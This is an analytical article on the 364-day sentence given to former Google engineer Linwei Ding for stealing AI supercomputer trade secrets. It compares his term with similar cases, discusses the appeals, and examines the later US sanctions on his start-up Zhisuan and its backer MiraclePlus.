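Ding's 364-day sentence is about twice the top of the defence's range and far below the range for a loss in the millions. It falls within the ranges for levels 10 to 12, which correspond to a loss between $15,000 and $95,000 if nothing else affects the level. But Chhabria could also have found no loss and sentenced him above the range, or found a large loss and sentenced him well below it.

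### Why unused secrets are hard to value

Under the manual, the loss is the actual loss or the intended loss, whichever is greater. Google's actual loss is hard to determine because the company kept all its documents and prosecutors had no evidence that anyone else had used them.

Intended loss covers only financial harm that the defendant "purposely sought to inflict." The theft convictions required less, because a jury can convict someone who merely knew that the theft would injure the owner. An engineer who copies his employer's designs to get a better job elsewhere may realise that his employer will lose an advantage without wanting it to lose money. He is guilty of theft, but his intended loss could be zero. So Ding's lawyers could make this argument without asking Chhabria to contradict the verdict.

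They also pointed to his low opinion of Ding as a founder. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because the manual counts intended harm even if it was unlikely or impossible. A hopeless plan to take $3 million from Google would still count as an intended loss of $3 million. Ding's incompetence helps him indirectly, because someone who never got as far as a product is unlikely to have written down how much of Google's business he hoped to take.

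Even a judge who was sure that Ding wanted to hurt Google would need to estimate the loss in dollars. One option is to use the cost of developing the information. Prosecutors had stressed that cost at trial, and the sentencing manual lists it among the things a judge may consider. But it measures what a thief saves rather than what the owner loses. Google still had the supercomputer designs it had paid for, and the experts disagreed about how much of the work an outsider could reuse. A judge would also have to decide how much of the spending went into developing the 15 secrets that, by the defence's count, the jury had found proven.

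In Shi's case the court used market share instead. Shi had documented plans to take business from Trelleborg, a competitor, and the court treated those plans as evidence of the loss he intended. Ding's pitches provide much less evidence of intended loss. He wanted to sell a platform in China, where Google doesn't run cloud data centres, so it isn't obvious which Google customers he would have taken. Prosecutors could reasonably answer that Google would lose its lead over other companies that build AI supercomputers, and that this lead is worth a lot even if no customer switches. That argument seems economically sound, but it doesn't yield a figure for the loss.

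The restitution can be consistent with a finding of no loss. A court can order a thief to repay some of what the victim spent helping investigators and prosecutors, such as the cost of employees' time, but the manual excludes those costs from loss. If Google's $189,000 covered such costs, it would have added nothing to Ding's range. If Chhabria had counted it all as loss from the theft, it would have added ten levels and brought the range to 21 to 27 months before other adjustments.

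### What "less one day" changes

Federal prisoners can earn up to 54 days off for each year of their sentence by behaving well, but only if the sentence is longer than one year. This is why defence lawyers often ask for a year and a day. With full credit, someone serving that sentence leaves after about 312 days. Ding's 364-day sentence is too short to earn the credit, so he could spend about 52 days longer in custody than that person. The Bureau of Prisons can still move him to a halfway house, or let him spend up to a tenth of the term at home.

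A sentence of 364 days instead of a year can make a large difference to a defendant who isn't a citizen, because immigration law classes a theft offence as an "aggravated felony" if the court imposes a term of at least one year. A green card holder with such a conviction is deportable and loses access to most of the ways an immigration judge could let him stay.

The 364-day sentence doesn't make Ding safe from deportation. A crime involving fraud or deceit is an aggravated felony if the victim lost more than $10,000, however short the sentence, and the government could try to use the restitution order as evidence of the loss. It could also argue that trade-secret theft is a "crime involving moral turpitude," a separate ground for deportation with its own conditions. Judges sometimes choose 364 days because of the immigration consequences, but the length alone doesn't show that Chhabria did.

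### What other engineers received

Ding received a shorter sentence than Anthony Levandowski, who also stole from Google, and Chenguang Gong, who took military technology, even though both of those men had pleaded guilty.

Levandowski, who had left Google for Uber, pleaded guilty to one of 33 counts. Judge William Alsup sentenced him to 18 months in prison, a $95,000 fine and $756,499 in restitution, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. In the *United States' Sentencing Memo* (2020), prosecutors had asked for 27 months, which they called the middle of the guideline range. That range would be 24 to 30 months, which applies to a loss of between $550,000 and $1.5 million after the usual reduction for a guilty plea. Prosecutors wanted a prison term to deter conduct they called "brazen and shocking,"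 according to Rosenblatt (2020) in *Ex-Uber exec gets 18-month prison term for trade theft from Google*. Levandowski never served the term because President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

Gong received 46 months, a $100,000 fine and an order to pay $77,408 in restitution. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California said he had transferred more than 3,600 files from his employer. They included technology that the U.S. government uses to detect nuclear missile launches, and systems that help fighter planes evade heat-seeking missiles. Prosecutors put the loss he intended at more than $3.5 million. After the reduction for a guilty plea, a loss just above that sum gives a sentencing range of 37 to 46 months. The loss figure can therefore account for the difference from Ding's sentence even before a judge considers the military use.

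Other sentences in Ding's federal district were shorter. Peter Kisang Kim, an engineer at the chipmaker Broadcom, stole trade secrets before he left and consulted them while working for a start-up based in China. He pleaded guilty, and Judge Beth Labson Freeman sentenced him to eight months in prison, according to *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison* from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. Kim's case may be the closest to Ding's, but Kim, unlike Ding, is known to have used what he took.

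Xiaolang Zhang stole secrets about Apple's car project and told the company after a trip to China that he would not be coming back. He was sentenced to only 120 days. Prosecutors had asked for a year, and he had to pay $146,984 in restitution, according to MacDailyNews' *Former Apple engineer who stole Project Titan trade secrets sentenced* (2024). The court minutes in *United States v. Xiaolang Zhang* (2024) help explain the short sentence. Judge Edward Davila granted a two-level reduction that prosecutors can request for defendants who help them, and then went lower still.

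| Defendant | Secrets | Convicted by | Prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaolang Zhang | Apple's car project | Guilty plea | 120 days |
| Peter Kisang Kim | Broadcom's chips | Guilty plea | 8 months |
| Linwei Ding | Google's AI supercomputers | Jury | 364 days |
| Anthony Levandowski | Google's self-driving cars | Guilty plea | 18 months, then pardoned |
| Chenguang Gong | Missile detection and defence | Guilty plea | 46 months |

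Some defendants serve no further time. An Israeli citizen who admitted conspiring to steal semiconductor design data was sentenced in Arizona to time served, The Jerusalem Post reported in *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*.

### Whether the term was too light

After the January verdict, Craig Missakian, the US attorney whose office prosecuted Ding, said the jury had sent a clear message that the theft "will not go unpunished," Bloomberg Law reported. A term of less than a year makes that message much weaker. Ding kept copying for almost a year and then lied to Google about it. He didn't plead guilty, so he had no claim to the reduction that Levandowski received, yet his term was a third shorter than Levandowski's. An engineer who expects to earn millions from a start-up might accept the risk of one year in prison.

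The best defense of the sentence is that Chhabria had to sentence Ding for what the government had proved, which was a theft for his own benefit, with no evidence that he shared the documents and no established loss to Google. Federal law also requires judges to impose a sentence no longer than necessary and to avoid unjustified differences between similar defendants. Kim, who pleaded guilty, used Broadcom's secrets at a Chinese company and got eight months. A guilty plea cuts a term by roughly a quarter in the middle of the sentencing table, so Kim might have received about eleven months without one. Ding's twelve-month sentence looks ordinary by that standard.

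The difference between Ding's sentence and Levandowski's is harder to justify. Levandowski took Google's secrets to a large, well-funded competitor, which made the danger to Google more immediate, but because he pleaded guilty, that arguably justifies less than the six-month difference between their sentences. Criminologists have generally found that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. Google took nearly 19 months to discover Ding's uploads, and a system that detected them on the first day would probably do more to deter other engineers than an extra year in prison.

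### The two appeals

Ding's appeal and the government's both go to the Ninth Circuit. The Constitution's ban on double jeopardy normally bars the government from appealing an acquittal.

Section 3731 of the federal criminal code lets prosecutors appeal some rulings that end a case in the defendant's favour. In a routine example, the U.S. Attorney for the Eastern District of California filed a *Notice of Appeal* (2026) against an order dismissing an indictment. The section doesn't allow an appeal where double jeopardy forbids further prosecution, so the government's right to appeal in Ding's case depends on the order of events.

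The Supreme Court explained why in *United States v. Wilson* (1975). A jury had convicted a union official of misusing union money to help pay for his daughter's wedding reception, and the judge then dismissed the case. The Supreme Court let the government appeal. It reasoned that double jeopardy protects people from a second trial, and that no second trial would be necessary because an appeals court that disagreed with the judge could restore the verdict. If Chhabria had acquitted Ding before the jury returned its verdict, there would have been no verdict to restore, and prosecutors could not have appealed even if they thought the acquittal was wrong.

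The appeals judges will decide for themselves whether the evidence of espionage was sufficient. They will apply the same test Chhabria did, which favours the government. That gives prosecutors a real chance, but they still face the gap between the charged uploads and Ding's contacts with state bodies. Prosecutors might win on some counts and lose on others, depending on when Ding uploaded the secrets in each category.

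If the government won its appeal, the espionage convictions would be restored and Ding would be sentenced again. The sentencing manual adds four levels for a thief who knew or intended that a foreign government or instrumentality would benefit, and raises the total offense level to at least 14. Even with no loss, Ding's range before other adjustments would then be 15 to 21 months instead of zero to six. Chhabria could again sentence him below the range.

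Ding has the harder appeal. Chhabria called the evidence that he meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan "overwhelming," and appeals courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view that prosecutors gave honest reasons for removing jurors. His complaint that the government never identified which parts of each document were secret may be more promising if he raises it again, because it is partly a question of law that the Ninth Circuit can decide for itself. If he won on that ground, he would probably face a new trial rather than be cleared of the charges.

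Chhabria found after the verdict that Ding was not a flight risk and let him stay out of custody until sentencing, Bloomberg Law reported. To remain free during the appeal, Ding must show again that he is unlikely to flee, and also that his appeal raises a substantial question that could lead to a reversal, a new trial or a much shorter term. News outlets have not reported whether he has begun his sentence. If he went to prison on the day Chhabria sentenced him, his 364-day term will end on 30 August 2027, quite possibly before the Ninth Circuit rules.

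## The sanctions on Ding's company and its investors

On 19 October 2026, almost seven weeks after the sentencing, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three entities tied to MiraclePlus. It acted under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act (PAIPA), signed in January 2023, which lets the government punish foreign companies over stolen trade secrets without taking them to court. The law doesn't require the theft to benefit a foreign government, so Ding's acquittal on the espionage counts didn't prevent the sanctions.

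The department gave three grounds for the sanctions, IANS reported. It found that Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in or benefited from significant theft of trade secrets, and that MiraclePlus had provided financial or other support connected to the theft. It named the other three entities only because of their ownership or control links to MiraclePlus. Two are venture capital funds that MiraclePlus manages, known as Phase I and Phase II. Phase I wholly owns the third, the Zhiyuan Enterprise Management Center.

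Rongshu is not on the list, although it was the only Chinese company Ding worked for during most of the charged thefts. He applied to MiraclePlus six weeks after the thefts ended. Ding is not on the list either, possibly because PAIPA applies only to foreign persons and green card holders count as US persons.

### How PAIPA works

1. At least once a year, the president must send Congress a report naming foreign people and companies involved in significant theft of Americans' trade secrets. In this case the State Department chose the names.
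2. The report can name four groups: those who knowingly engaged in or benefited from the theft, those who gave it significant support, entities that either group owns or controls or that act for them, and the chief executives and directors of companies in the first two groups.
3. For each company named, the president must impose at least five measures from a menu of twelve. Individuals face a freeze on their assets and a ban on entering the United States.
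4. The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, publishes the financial measures and enforces them.
5. The president can waive sanctions in the national interest, or end them by certifying to Congress that the target has stopped the activity.

The statute also requires the theft to have caused, or be likely to cause, a significant threat. The law firm Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* summarises this as a threat to US national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability. The statute doesn't define "significant" or "benefited", or set a minimum value for the stolen secrets. "Knowingly" covers people who should have known as well as those who did.

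The law applies only to thefts on or after 5 January 2023, and the State Department's finding on Zhisuan, which ABC News quotes, includes that date. More than half of the 105 documents were already in Ding's account by then, so the sanctions must be based either on what he took in early 2023 or on a broader view of the theft that includes the December download.

Zhisuan does not fit easily into the first group. Ding didn't incorporate it until October 2023, so it could not have taken part in the charged uploads. It could have benefited from them later, but there is no evidence that Ding used the documents to build anything. The best argument that it benefited is probably that he convinced investors he could replicate Google's platform, a more credible promise from someone who had Google's designs. But he didn't tell them he had the designs, and his job at Google may have been enough to convince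 them. In its quoted finding, the department repeats the law's wording, "engaged in, or benefitted from," without specifying which applies.

The sanctions and the criminal case differ in almost every other respect:

| | Ding's criminal case | PAIPA sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A jury, whose verdict the judge can overturn for lack of evidence | Officials in the executive branch |
| Standard of proof | Beyond a reasonable doubt | None set by the law; a court would normally ask only whether the decision was reasonable |
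| Foreign state | Intended or known benefit required for espionage, but not for theft | No link required |
| Knowledge | Required | Required of those who steal, but not of those who support them |
| Chance to respond | Before the verdict | Usually after the listing, by asking for removal or suing |
| Result | Prison, a fine and restitution | Frozen assets and bans on doing business |

### Frozen assets or an investment ban?

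News reports disagreed about whether the sanctions froze the entities' assets. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), which carries a Voice of America report, mentions a ban on American investment and says the five are on a "non-blocking" Treasury list, meaning one that doesn't freeze assets. EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026) reports that the entities' assets within US jurisdiction are frozen.

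EconoTimes is right. OFAC put the entities on its Non-SDN Menu-Based Sanctions List, which is separate from its better-known list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs), whose assets are normally frozen. It originally used the menu-based list for partial restrictions, so the confusion is understandable. But the October notice sets out five measures, and the first is a freeze:

- **Property:** everything the entity owns or has an interest in is blocked, and all transactions with it are prohibited, except imports of goods.
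- **Loans:** US financial institutions may not lend it more than $10 million in any 12 months, with an exception set out in the law.
- **Foreign exchange:** currency transactions under US jurisdiction are prohibited if the entity has any interest in them.
- **Banking:** so are transfers and payments between or through financial institutions.
- **Investment:** Americans may not buy significant amounts of its shares or debt.

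The freeze makes most of the other measures redundant. It already bars American banks from doing any business with MiraclePlus, so the $10 million limit on loans adds nothing. The department had to choose at least five measures and chose five. It did not put the companies on the Commerce Department's export blacklist, which can restrict even some foreign-made goods that use American technology, or bar their officers from the United States. Either step might have added to the freeze's effect.

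The ban on all transactions except imports of goods leaves very little that a venture capital firm could do with Americans. *VC机构奇绩被美国制裁* (2026), a commentary published by the Chinese business news site Huxiu, correctly says that the measures include a freeze, but it seems to overstate the difference when it argues that they fall far short of full SDN sanctions.

OFAC also issued two general licences, which permit transactions that the sanctions would otherwise prohibit. One carries over permissions from its rules on cyber-related sanctions. The other gives people until 19 January 2027 to wind down their dealings with MiraclePlus, the three linked entities and certain companies in which they hold a majority stake. The wind-down licence doesn't cover Zhisuan, EconoTimes reports.

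The sanctions will probably have the most practical effect on MiraclePlus. Zhisuan has no known customers, and its founder has been in the United States since before his arrest. MiraclePlus has invested in more than 500 startups, according to Huxiu. Those startups are not themselves frozen, because MiraclePlus usually takes about 7 percent of each, and OFAC normally extends a freeze to a company only if sanctioned owners hold at least half of it.

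The two sanctioned funds raise money in yuan and probably hold most of their assets in China, where an American freeze can't reach them. Huxiu notes that MiraclePlus's dollar fund isn't listed, but says its American investors, banks and partners may still pull back. They have reason to be careful because the management company is also sanctioned, and an investor in the dollar fund would need to know whether any fees go to that company. Start-ups may lose business too. Huxiu says that when the US government restricted American investment in Chinese technology, some US companies suspended work with Chinese partners the rules didn't cover.

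### The first use of the law

The State Department had used PAIPA only once before. On 24 February 2026, it sanctioned the Russian national Sergey Zelenyuk, his company Matrix (which trades as Operation Zero) and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). Operation Zero buys and resells exploits, which are programs or techniques that use a flaw in software to break into it.

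Those sanctions also followed a criminal case against an insider. Peter Williams, an Australian who had run a hacking-tools business owned by the American defence contractor L3Harris, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to stealing trade secrets. He had sold at least eight exploit components to a Russian broker for promised payments of millions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Steptoe's *The Trump Administration Targets Trade Secret Theft Through First-of-Its-Kind Sanctions* says the Justice, Treasury and State Departments coordinated the February measures, and predicts a broader approach to enforcing trade-secret law.

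The October sanctions were broader. Operation Zero's business was buying exploits, and it paid Williams for the stolen ones. Without a buyer he would have had much less reason to steal them, so sanctioning the buyer could deter similar thefts. MiraclePlus, by contrast, agreed to buy a share of a start-up, and there is no evidence that it asked for Google's documents or received any. Huxiu calls this the first time the law has been extended from those who steal secrets to those who invest in them. That description wrongly treats Operation Zero as a thief rather than a customer, but extending sanctions from customers to investors is still a large step.

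### How the sanctions fit with the court's ruling

The State Department's announcement seems to have omitted the espionage counts. IANS and *October 19, 2026* (2026), a post on the sanctions blog Mr. Sanctions, both say it cited Ding's conviction on seven counts of theft, and neither mentions the espionage verdict or the August acquittal. According to Mr. Sanctions, the department said the theft benefited Ding and China-based technology companies, which is close to what Chhabria found in June. It also called the stolen technology "super intelligence," the Trump administration's term for AI.

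Some news coverage was less careful. China Money Network reported that a jury convicted Ding of espionage for China but didn't mention that the judge threw out that part of the verdict.

Leaving out the acquittal makes the announcement incomplete but doesn't weaken its legal basis. Section 1831 concerns who benefits from a theft, while PAIPA mainly concerns the danger to the United States, so a theft that benefits only a private company can qualify under PAIPA if the danger is serious enough. Even if Ding had been acquitted on every count, the department could have reached its own conclusion under a lower standard of proof.

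The sanctions are harder to reconcile with Chhabria's view of how serious the theft was. He called it "feeble," found that Ding had never built a product from the documents, and sentenced him to about a year in prison. To impose them, the State Department had to conclude that the same theft was significant and had contributed, or was likely to contribute, to a significant threat to the country. IANS reports the department's reasoning in general terms: the material concerned technologies critical to American innovation and competitiveness, and stealing such technology threatens jobs, companies and potentially national security.

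That reasoning explains why AI secrets matter but not how these documents, held by a company with three employees, threatened the United States. The department could argue more convincingly that Ding was about to leave for Beijing, where a larger company might have obtained the documents. The law covers likely threats as well as actual ones. But by October 2026 the FBI had long since seized his devices, and there was still no public evidence that anyone in China had a copy.

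### What MiraclePlus did and knew

The State Department accuses MiraclePlus of investing seed money in Zhisuan and, according to Huxiu, of giving Ding a platform to present the company. In the investment agreement, which Huxiu found in the court file, the Phase II fund agreed to pay 5.026 million yuan (about $700,000) for a 7 percent stake. That would be a large sum for a start-up of Zhisuan's size.

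MiraclePlus denies having invested, and China's company register offers some evidence for this. Zhisuan's entry lists Ding as the only shareholder and shows no changes since the company was founded on 17 October 2023. If the deal never closed, the department's finding about seed funding would be wrong, or at least badly worded, and MiraclePlus's support would consist mainly of the incubator programme and a slot at Demo Day. It is hard to see those as "significant" support for a theft, since MiraclePlus gives much the same to every start-up it admits.

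Timing is a problem even if MiraclePlus paid in full. It signed the agreement seven months after the last charged upload, and Huxiu asks how that money could have supported a theft that had already happened. Huxiu suggests that the theft continued and that Zhisuan was used to make money from it. Prosecutors made a similar argument about the December download, and Chhabria told them that the crime was already complete. His view doesn't bind the State Department, which may also rely on wording in PAIPA about goods or services provided to benefit significantly from a theft. Still, the department is asking the public to accept a link across roughly the same gap in time that led prosecutors to lose the espionage convictions.

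In the published accounts of its findings, the department doesn't allege that MiraclePlus knew about the theft. PAIPA doesn't require it to, because the law uses the word "knowingly" for those who steal secrets or benefit from them but not for those who support them. EconoTimes notes that the finding doesn't establish that MiraclePlus itself took any of Google's material.

The investors had warning signs. Ding told them he would replicate Google's platform, and the Google executive he gave as a reference apparently had only a Gmail address. A call to Google's switchboard might have exposed him. But MiraclePlus apparently thought he had left Google, which made his promise less suspicious. Huxiu adds that seed investors bet quickly and rarely examine a founder's code, which founders often refuse to show. This is a fair account of how incubators work, but it also explains why they would be useful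 to a dishonest founder.

If the department's interpretation is correct, other incubators that back engineers from American companies face the same risk. They can't realistically check every founder's work history against a former employer's confidential files, but they could ask for proof that a founder has resigned, which would have been enough in Ding's case.

### The replies from MiraclePlus and Beijing

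According to TMTPost, MiraclePlus said in its statement of 20 October that OFAC had listed some of its entities without contacting it first. MiraclePlus said it was talking to the relevant parties and hoped to have the sanctions lifted soon. Huxiu also objected that MiraclePlus was never a party to Ding's trial and so had no chance to answer the evidence. MiraclePlus's founder, Lu Qi, whom the department did not sanction, does not appear to have commented separately.

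MiraclePlus has a reasonable case for removal if it can show that it never paid. It could also argue that PAIPA lets the president end sanctions once the activity has stopped, and that this theft ended in 2023. But the president makes that decision, and a court would probably hesitate to second-guess a finding about national security.

China's commerce ministry expressed "firm opposition" to the sanctions the same day, ABC News reported. It said they seriously harmed Chinese companies' legitimate rights, urged Washington to correct its mistake and promised unspecified "necessary measures". It also said that China's AI progress came from long-term research and investment and had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets. Ding's case is poor evidence against that claim, since nobody has shown that any Chinese system uses what he took.

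China could respond under Article 12 of its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. Huxiu notes that this provision forbids organisations and individuals to carry out, or help carry out, discriminatory measures by foreign states against Chinese citizens and organisations. A bank with branches in China and the United States could therefore break American law if it processed a payment for MiraclePlus, or risk a lawsuit in China if it refused.
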